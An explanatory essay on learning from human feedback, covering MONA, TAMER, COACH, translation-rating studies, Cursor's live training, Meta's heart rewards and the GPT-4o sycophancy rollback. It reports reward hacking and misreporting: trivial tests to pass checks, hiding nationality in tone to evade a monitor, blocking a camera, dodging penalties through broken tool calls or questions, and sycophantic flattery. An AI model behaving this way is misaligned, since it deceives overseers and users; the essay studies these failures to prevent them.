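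Paul Christiano proposed a different remedy in *Approval directed agents* (2014). His agent would choose each action by how highly its overseer would rate it, whereas most designs give an agent a goal and let it find whatever actions achieve it. *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up essay, specifies that the rating is the one the overseer would give "upon reflection". *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains that, in principle, such an agent would not lie, because its overseer would not want it to. However, a verdict reached in three minutes is a poor substitute for the rating an overseer would give upon reflection.

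In *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method along these lines. An overseer rates each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. Training gives the step no credit for later outcomes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ is the one that maximises

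$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

where the sum covers all later rewards and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. MONA replaces that sum with the overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval for the step.

Suppose the support desk's model first summarises a complaint and then proposes a refund, which earns 1 if the reviewer approves it. The overseer rates an honest summary 0.6 and a slanted one 0.5. The refund has a 50% chance of approval after the honest summary and a 90% chance after the slanted one. If later rewards count fully, the expected total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for the honest summary and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for the slanted one, so ordinary training favours the slanted summary. MONA favours the honest one because it compares only the overseer's ratings of the summaries, 0.6 and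 0.5. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the slant would influence the reviewer, as long as the slanted summary doesn't look better to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step. MONA therefore does not protect against a single persuasive answer like those in the study by Wen and colleagues, or against a misleading reply that the desk's reviewers judge on its own.

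It also conflicts with most methods of credit assignment. The value estimates that traced a rejected refund to turn 3 would also reward a slanted summary that helped win an approval. A company that trains on long tasks has to choose between learning from a step's later effects and removing the model's incentive to plan around the reviewer.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The overseer rated whether each test was correct but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers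 had prompted the model to program badly at first so that training could improve it.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

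The third experiment used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so the agent can score twice by blocking the camera. Using the original data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. When trained with MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

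How the overseer forms the approval matters. In one version of the loan test, the approval for the summary was based on the result a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the task. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though training still ignored later rewards.

This result need not contradict the remedy in *RLHS*, because the two concern different problems. Liang and colleagues showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The shopping assistants then became more honest, and in an online study real people made better purchases and were more satisfied. Knowing the outcome helps an evaluator recognize a false claim about a product. But if the outcome itself can be gamed, as in the loan test, rewarding earlier steps for that outcome encourages the model to set it up in advance.

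### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained normally, because it can't learn plans whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. This limitation matters less at a support desk, where an experienced reviewer should be able to see the value of most good replies.

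The time reviewers would need is a more serious problem. Rating every step of a 40-turn task takes 40 judgements, so the desk's 300 a day would cover seven or eight tasks. The experiments avoided this by using automatic ratings, and a company would probably need a learned model of approval too. In Heath's best run with such a model, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show how learned approval would do after full training.

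### Noticing and repairing

Gaming may not last long if people notice the results. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport, and developers can then change the reward or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching. In January 2025 they thought it was enough for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring before trying MONA. They worried that more capable models would find strategies nobody could recognise as cheating.

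But customers have little reason to report an error that pleases them, such as an undeserved refund, and the therapist's users were pleased with the harmful advice.

Repairs can also shift gaming into forms that are harder to detect, as happened with the filtered booking assistant. The loan test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the penalty evidently wasn't what made the model hide nationality in its tone. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed nationality through tone.

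The support desk could detect a large change fairly quickly by rechecking its reviewers' work. If the share of faulty replies that reviewers miss rises from 25% to 35%, the desk needs about 325 faulty replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 40% of escalated replies faulty, that means rechecking about 810 escalated replies per version, or less than three days' worth. A rise confined to a small group of customers would take much longer to detect.

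### Trained reviewers

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of people who review outputs for a living. The study by Wen and colleagues comes closest, because its evaluators were competent and paid for accuracy. Many of the freelancers said they were teachers, writers or editors. Skilled evaluators with good incentives can evidently still be misled, at least in the programming task, where the evidence is stronger.

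But those evaluators saw each problem only once and could only mark an answer right or wrong. A refund reviewer applies the same policy every day, can look up the order, and can correct one wrong number without rejecting the whole reply. Over several months, she might learn to recognise the model's misleading replies, or she might come to trust it and read less carefully. The experiments didn't follow evaluators for long enough to show which. Gaming is probably least likely where checking is quick, such as comparing a refund with the order total, and more likely where checking takes much longer than reading, such as verifying the summary of a 40-minute phone call.

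## Experiments with people who correct

Long before reviewers checked language models' drafts, people trained simple agents in experiments by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Much of this work used far smaller systems than today's language models. But because real people made the judgements, the experiments can show how consistent people are and how their standards shift, which simulated users cannot.

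### Training by key press

The best-known early method is TAMER. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested it on two simple games. A person watches the agent play and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict the signal for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the signals it expects later, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. TAMER resembles MONA in this respect, with a person supplying the approval.

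In a fast game, the agent has taken several more actions by the time a person reacts, so TAMER divides each signal among the recent ones. Action $i$ gets a share $c_i$, which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, given typical human reaction times. If $f_i$ is a list of numbers describing the action and its situation, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar f)\,\bar f, \qquad \bar f = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

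Here $h$ is the trainer's signal, $w$ is the weights that predict it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The term in brackets is the prediction error. In one of the games, a car that had to rock its way out of a valley acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with all delays in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

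Nineteen people trained the car and nine trained agents to play Tetris. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while one automated method needed about 120 games to reach 50. Other automated methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) later applied the idea to the Atari game Bowling, where the agent beat its trainers after seven minutes of training.

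Reaction times matter little in a review queue, because the software records which draft each verdict is about. The idea of predicting the judge's verdicts did carry over to text, in the form of reward models.

### Praise depends on past behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation always deserves the same signal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people don't judge this way. They had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green squares. For the first two rounds, the researchers scripted each dog to walk straight through the green squares, take a slow detour around them, or take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

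People rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. Those whose dog had previously crossed the green squares gave it an average of 9.8, while those who had already seen the detour gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. People were evidently judging the dog against its past behaviour.

An advantage works the same way, because it compares an action with what the agent normally does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which puts the person's signal $f$ into the policy gradient in place of the advantage:

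$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

Here $a_{t-d}$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_{t-d}$, and $d$ is the trainer's delay in time steps. The running total $e$ lets a signal affect earlier actions too, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly that effect fades. The delay needs adjusting for each task and trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked in its task. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant of COACH converges if the signals equal the advantage.

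COACH taught a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers. TAMER tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, which added up to a large signal. A later, single reward for staying still was smaller than that total, so it lowered the reward TAMER predicted for that action, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any reward makes an action more likely.

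If the support desk's reviewers also judge replies against what they are used to, the approval rate is a poor measure of progress. A reviewer might approve a clumsy but accurate reply in March and reject the same reply in October, once the model usually writes better ones. The rate could stay at 70% while the replies improved. A reward model trained on both months would also get contradictory labels for the same text. Reviewers who follow a written refund policy probably drift less than people scolding a virtual dog, but they still have to decide whether a reply is good enough to send, and that standard can shift. The desk could measure the drift by mixing some replies from an old version of the model into the queue. If the approval rate for those replies falls, the reviewers have probably become stricter.

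### Ratings from shoppers

Unlike the people who trained the dog, shoppers who rate a translation may not be trying to teach. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to about 69,000 product titles translated from English into Spanish. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), and the experts barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.12).

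The table shows how different ways of training on this log changed the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.2 |
| Randomly shuffled ratings as the reward | 28.2 |
| Imitating all the logged translations | 34.5 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.4 |
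| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

Real ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. The large gains came almost entirely from imitating eBay's existing translation system, which was already adapted to product titles. A company that trained only on approved drafts and saw an improvement might wrongly credit its reviewers, when a random selection of drafts would have helped just as much.

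The researchers had more success with searches. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, training rewarded the model for using words from that query. The score for matching shoppers' words rose to 68.1, from 63.2 when the model was trained to imitate the logged translations. The benefit was fairly narrow, because BLEU hardly changed and the matching score was close to what the training had rewarded. Still, a search gives better evidence than a star rating, because the shopper chose those words to find something, while a rating could reflect the product, the photograph or the delivery.

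### Scores, comparisons and marked errors

Raters who scored consistently agreed more with one another. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 students score 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 students compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each rater's strictness raised agreement on scores to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51.

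The team trained reward models on these judgements and used them for reinforcement learning. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with scores and to 27.8 with comparisons. Keeping only the consistent raters gave 28.1 again, so the higher agreement did not improve BLEU. Training on computer-generated scores for the same 800 translations gave 28.2, so noise in the human scores lowered BLEU very little. The shortage of judgements lowered it far more, since unlimited computer-generated scores gave 32.5. But the reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, and the main comparison has no run that used those alone, so it is uncertain how much the human scores contributed.

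The team also averaged the scores across raters, which a review queue cannot do. If 16 raters have an agreement of 0.28 and make independent errors, their average has a reliability of about 0.86. A support desk with equally inconsistent reviewers and one verdict per reply would have a reliability of 0.28. This experiment gives the desk no reason to think its verdicts are worse because reviewers judge one draft instead of comparing several, although developers of language models have mostly chosen comparisons over scores.

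A third study tested whether people need to write corrections. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten annotators, mostly translation students, to correct some English-to-German translations and only mark the wrong words in others. Each annotator corrected 100 sentences, marked another 100, and could choose either method for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

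Training on about 1,000 marked sentences or about 1,000 corrected ones raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6. In the marked sentences, each word marked wrong got a reward of −0.5 and every other word got 0.5. A fifth of the corrections took about as much work as all the markings, but training on that fifth raised BLEU only to 24.1. Random markings also gave 24.1, so it mattered which words the annotators marked. Three bilingual judges then compared samples of each trained model's translations with the original model's. They judged about 64% of the translations at least as good for the model trained on markings, and 65% for the model trained on corrections. These gains are modest, since more than a third of the translations were worse in both cases.

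In the same study, annotators changed all but 0.3% of the sentences they were asked to correct, but left 26% unmarked when they were asked only to mark errors. Asking for a correction apparently encourages people to make unnecessary changes. Annotators also missed errors in text that read smoothly. For example, the model had turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the mistake.

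The desk could adopt marking by asking reviewers to highlight what is wrong with a reply before rejecting it. Its 30 rejections a day would then show which words were at fault, with much less work than rewriting 30 replies. But reviewers can't highlight what is missing, so they would still have to write something when a reply leaves out a refund date. The annotators also agreed less about what to mark than about what to correct, with an alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.54.

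### What doctors' edits add

Yao and colleagues trained their word-level method on edits by doctors and scribes, who changed on average only about 6% of the tokens in the model's drafts. Independently written notes differed from the drafts in about 46% of tokens.

DPO may have done worse than the word-level method because it treats the whole draft as the rejected text, including the 94% that the doctor kept. On a small model, the word-level method scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the edited notes, and the better of two DPO runs scored 0.379. Nobody has shown that the gap would be the same for a large model.

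Training on the edits also made the model worse at notes like those in its original training data. Its ROUGE-1 score on these notes fell from 36.1 to 34.3 after it imitated the edits, and to 34.8 after word-level training. Yao and colleagues restored the score to 36.3 by adding one old example for every two new ones and treating the old reference notes as if they were edits. A support desk that trains its model mainly on escalated refunds could similarly mix in older delivery examples to keep its delivery answers from getting worse.

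Privacy rules kept the researchers from having people judge the results on the doctors' own notes, so the evidence for those notes comes from word overlap and GPT-4's rankings. The researchers also could not tell whether a doctor had changed a phrase because it was wrong or because she preferred different wording.

### Learning from a player's next message

A person working with a model often reveals whether its last action was right without formally judging it. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game. A player describes three to five of ten abstract shapes, and a model that handles text and images has to select them. If it picks the wrong shape, the player usually objects or rephrases the description.

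After each round of about 330 games, an untrained copy of the model read the players' messages and labelled each selection as good or bad. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the good selections. After six rounds, its success rate had risen from 31% to 82%. The researchers brought back the original model in the last round, and it won only 33% of its games, so the players' growing experience doesn't explain the improvement. Pairs of people won every game. The whole experiment, including other versions of the method, took 7,230 games and cost $11,180.

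Training on the good selections alone worked better than any version that also penalised the bad ones. Chen and colleagues explain that a model with many possible actions learns little from a penalty on one of them. Ignoring outputs without positive feedback helped in this game, although Fernandes and colleagues list it as a disadvantage of imitation.

The game suits this kind of learning unusually well. Players could see immediately whether a selection was right, and they could not win unless it was. The labels were also accurate, with very few bad selections labelled as good. By contrast, a customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund policy may thank the model and leave without noticing the mistake. Since 2025, experiments with hindsight teachers have used what the person wrote, whereas Chen and colleagues used only whether it was favourable.

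### Takeovers by robot operators

A person supervising a robot can signal disapproval by taking over the controls. *RLIF* (2023) treats the takeover as a negative reward and trains the robot to avoid situations that lead to one. Imitation learning would instead copy what the operator did next, so it depends heavily on the operator's skill. With RLIF, the operator has to recognise trouble but does not have to be an expert at getting out of it.

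For text, the equivalent would be to give every edited or rejected reply a negative reward and ignore the reviewer's replacement. This could suit a reviewer who reliably spots bad replies but rewrites them in a hurry. However, a safety driver watches the whole journey, so the absence of a takeover suggests that the driving was acceptable. The absence of a correction is not similar evidence for the 9,700 support replies that go straight to customers, because nobody reviews them.

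*π*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines corrections with information about whether the robot succeeded. Its method, RECAP, trains a robot-control model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A second model estimates how well a task is going, and RECAP uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than a threshold. The control model receives that label as an extra input during training. After training, developers can set the label to "better" to get the kind of action that had that label in the training data.

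The same approach is possible with text. Fernandes and colleagues describe training a model on

$$-\log \pi(y\mid x, f)$$

where $f$ is the feedback on output $y$. The desk could put "approved" or "rejected" in front of each draft during training and always put "approved" in front of live requests. This would make use of the 30 rejected drafts without a rewritten version of each. It would also depend on the two labels marking a real difference in quality.

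### What an approval is worth

The model in the shape game learned best from approvals alone, while the translation model learned nothing from eBay's five-star ratings. The support desk's 210 daily approvals could be as useful as the game's approvals or as useless as eBay's ratings, depending on how many of them follow a careful reading.

Suppose careful reviewers would approve 70% of replies from the current version of the model and 72% from a new one. Now let a share $\rho$ of verdicts be routine approvals, which a reviewer gives without reading. If careful reviewers would approve a proportion $p$, the desk records

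$$\rho + (1-\rho)\,p$$

Every difference between good and bad replies shrinks to $1-\rho$ times its original size. The table shows how many verdicts the desk then needs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Routine approvals | Recorded approval rates | Verdicts per version | Days at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% and 72% | 8,070 | 27 |
| 50% | 85% and 86% | 19,400 | 65 |
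| 90% | 97% and 97.2% | 110,400 | 368 |

With 90% routine approvals, the difference shrinks to a tenth of its original size, while the random variation falls only to a little over a third. The desk therefore needs almost 14 times as many verdicts. Training also suffers, because each batch of verdicts contains much less information about which replies were better.

An individual approval then provides almost no information. If 70% of replies are good and careful reviewers make no mistakes, an approved reply has a 72% chance of being good, barely better than a random reply. Every rejected reply is still bad, because reviewers reject only replies they have read. Training only on approved replies, which worked well in the shape game, would mostly teach the model to keep replying as it already does.

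A recorded approval rate of 97% may mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that most of the outputs deserved approval, as may be true of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Agreement between reviewers doesn't help much unless someone corrects it for chance, because two people who each approve 97% of drafts at random will agree on about 94% of them.

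A better test is to add replies with known faults to the queue. If reviewers approve 45 out of 50 of them, the desk has a serious problem, whether reviewers aren't reading the replies or are missing the faults. Escalation makes this test safe because the software can withhold a planted reply after a reviewer approves it.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as likely to give routine approval to a bad reply as to a good one. If they skim long, confident replies more often than short ones, training will favour long, confident replies, and more data won't correct that.

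Increasing the reward to make up for routine approvals wouldn't help, because it would increase the noise equally. Knowing which approvals were routine would help only a little, shortening the comparison from 368 days per version to 269, because the desk would still get only 30 careful verdicts a day. Escalating fewer replies would help much more if it persuaded reviewers to read them. With 100 careful verdicts a day and no routine ones, the comparison would take 81 days per version.

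## Reports from deployed products

A popular product can collect far more verdicts than the support desk's 300 a day. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, because the model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. With that much traffic, a company can release a new version, see how people respond and train on the responses within hours. But most of these people are users whom nobody appointed to check the model's work.

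### Cursor Tab and a rival

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. If requests arrive at an even rate, Tab receives 25 to 33 million of them in that time. The data is nearly always fresh because the cycle is so short, and with so many requests, no single programmer's careless click matters much.

The version that Cursor trained this way, with a threshold reward, makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before but reject fewer. For example, if the old version made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

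A very good filter could have achieved nearly the same result. Removing 210 suggestions that users would have rejected raises the acceptance rate by 27%. Real filters also remove some good suggestions, so the model probably learned to write better ones too, or perhaps shorter ones that are easier to accept. Jackson and colleagues don't report how suggestion length changed.

GitHub achieved similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions without using live users' responses as rewards. It first trained a model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, trained a model to imitate them, and improved it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a large reasoning model. Finally, GitHub tests the most promising versions on a small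 share of live requests and compares how often users accept or hide their suggestions.

The table compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes together.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
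| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The products differ too much for the table to show which method is better, but Copilot's results suggest that Tab could have improved without live rewards. GitHub also reports its failures, which is unusual. It tested nearly 30 candidates over one summer, and none was good enough to replace the May version.

Tab's training also suffers from selective labels. When the model stops making a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor gets no evidence that stopping was a mistake, unless randomness in the model's choices still produces such a suggestion.

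### How Composer learns from its users

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, also learns from live use. Jackson and colleagues explain that simulated training reproduces a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, who directs the agent and reacts to its work. Training on real sessions avoids the errors of a simulated user. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interactions.
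2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to change the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant drops in performance.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to on-policy. This speed also reduces the risk of what Jackson and colleagues call over-optimising, or reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

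The tests in the fourth step can catch a loss of coding ability, but they can miss bad habits that they don't measure. A benchmark can also become less reliable over time. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its code had accidentally entered the training data of a later model. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor could not determine how much.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 at the same time. After live training, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may itself have reduced dissatisfaction.

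Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error bars. If 10% of conversations originally included a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% relative drop would bring the rate to about 9.7%. Reliably detecting that change takes about 142,000 conversations per version. Cursor could collect that many quickly, but the support desk would need about 947 days of verdicts to cover both versions. Small gains like these may still add up when a company can make several updates a day.

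### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer often needs to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because discarded examples could not receive a negative reward.

Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls. Discarding an example has the same effect on training as giving it an average score, so the model scored better by making a broken call than by attempting a task it would probably fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and treating them as negative.

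In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

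Cursor hasn't published the faulty reward, but this could happen if a good edit earned 0, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. Asking would then never be worse than editing, even when the model was 99% sure of the edit. By contrast, Tab's threshold reward gives more for an accepted suggestion than for silence, so the model should make a suggestion once acceptance is likely enough.

A support model that can hand cases to a person could exploit the same kind of gap by handing over every difficult refund. The approval rate on its remaining drafts would rise, so the support desk would also have to monitor how often the model drafts a reply.

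Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will notice the problem, so each attempt acts as a bug report. This is convincing when an agent cheats by no longer editing code, but less so when the cheating pleases the user. They themselves make the argument conditional on the reward capturing what users want.

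### Longer tasks and newer models

Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because users would be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

A finished result is easier to judge in some ways, since the program either does what the user wanted or doesn't. But if the user gives one verdict instead of 20 on separate edits, that verdict has to serve as the reward for all 20, and the user may never look at most of the edits. The hints that Cursor inserted at faulty turns when training Composer 2.5 could help, but someone or something still has to find those turns.

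It is unclear how much Cursor's newest models rely on live training. Cursor built Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of data that included programmers' interactions with agents. Cursor's description of the reinforcement learning covers difficult problems in constructed environments and doesn't mention live training. The product changed its name from Cursor to Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

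### Meta's "love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. At that rate, the support desk's 10,000 daily replies would get about ten hearts a day.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Thumbs-up ratings predicted this less strongly. Hearts were most common in personal conversations, recommendations and help with personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a friendly conversation.

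The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts in this set to 10%, or 100,000 positive examples, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at the normal rate. They treated the other 900,000 messages as negative, although many users presumably liked an answer and didn't react.

Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

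They also tested whether a reward model needs pairs of answers to the same question, which neither hearts nor ordinary approvals provide. They took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad based on the original comparison. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is encouraging for approvals and rejections, but the support desk would need 333 days to collect 100,000 verdicts. The test labels came from direct comparisons, so they were probably less noisy than verdicts on single drafts.

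### What more hearts cost

Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two others, which scored helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters wrote four answers. Training reinforced the highest-scoring one and included a KL penalty.

All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight for hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The first three columns of results come from separate tests.

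| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Needless refusals | Change in rate of hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | +28% |

Both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules more often than the baseline. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness also fell, by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero, but the decline itself is clear.

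The 28% rise is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% rise is less certain, since its interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, although they assigned users to versions and one user may send many prompts. If correlation between prompts from the same user raised the variance of the estimate by just 17%, the smaller rise would no longer be statistically significant.

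The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye too often. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages with the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

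But goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If each extra message with "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the increase in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% of the total would raise the overall heart rate by about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found throughout the model's answers. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Removing the goodbyes would therefore still leave a model whose training favoured cheerfulness over helpfulness.

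Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the answer also has a high helpfulness score, so that a pointless goodbye earns no reward. They did not test this. They also report no retention figures for the trained versions, although the link with retention was a main reason for choosing hearts.

### The GPT-4o update

A few weeks before Meta's study came out, OpenAI had to withdraw a model that it had trained partly on user feedback. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

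The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding user ratings to the reward can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main reward scores haven't changed.

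The evidence that thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy is fairly good, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much, because the company did not publish its weights or retrain the model without the new reward. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before release, automated tests showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was poor protection against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that training had rewarded. If flattery raises those ratings, it improves the model's results in both training and the test.

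By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

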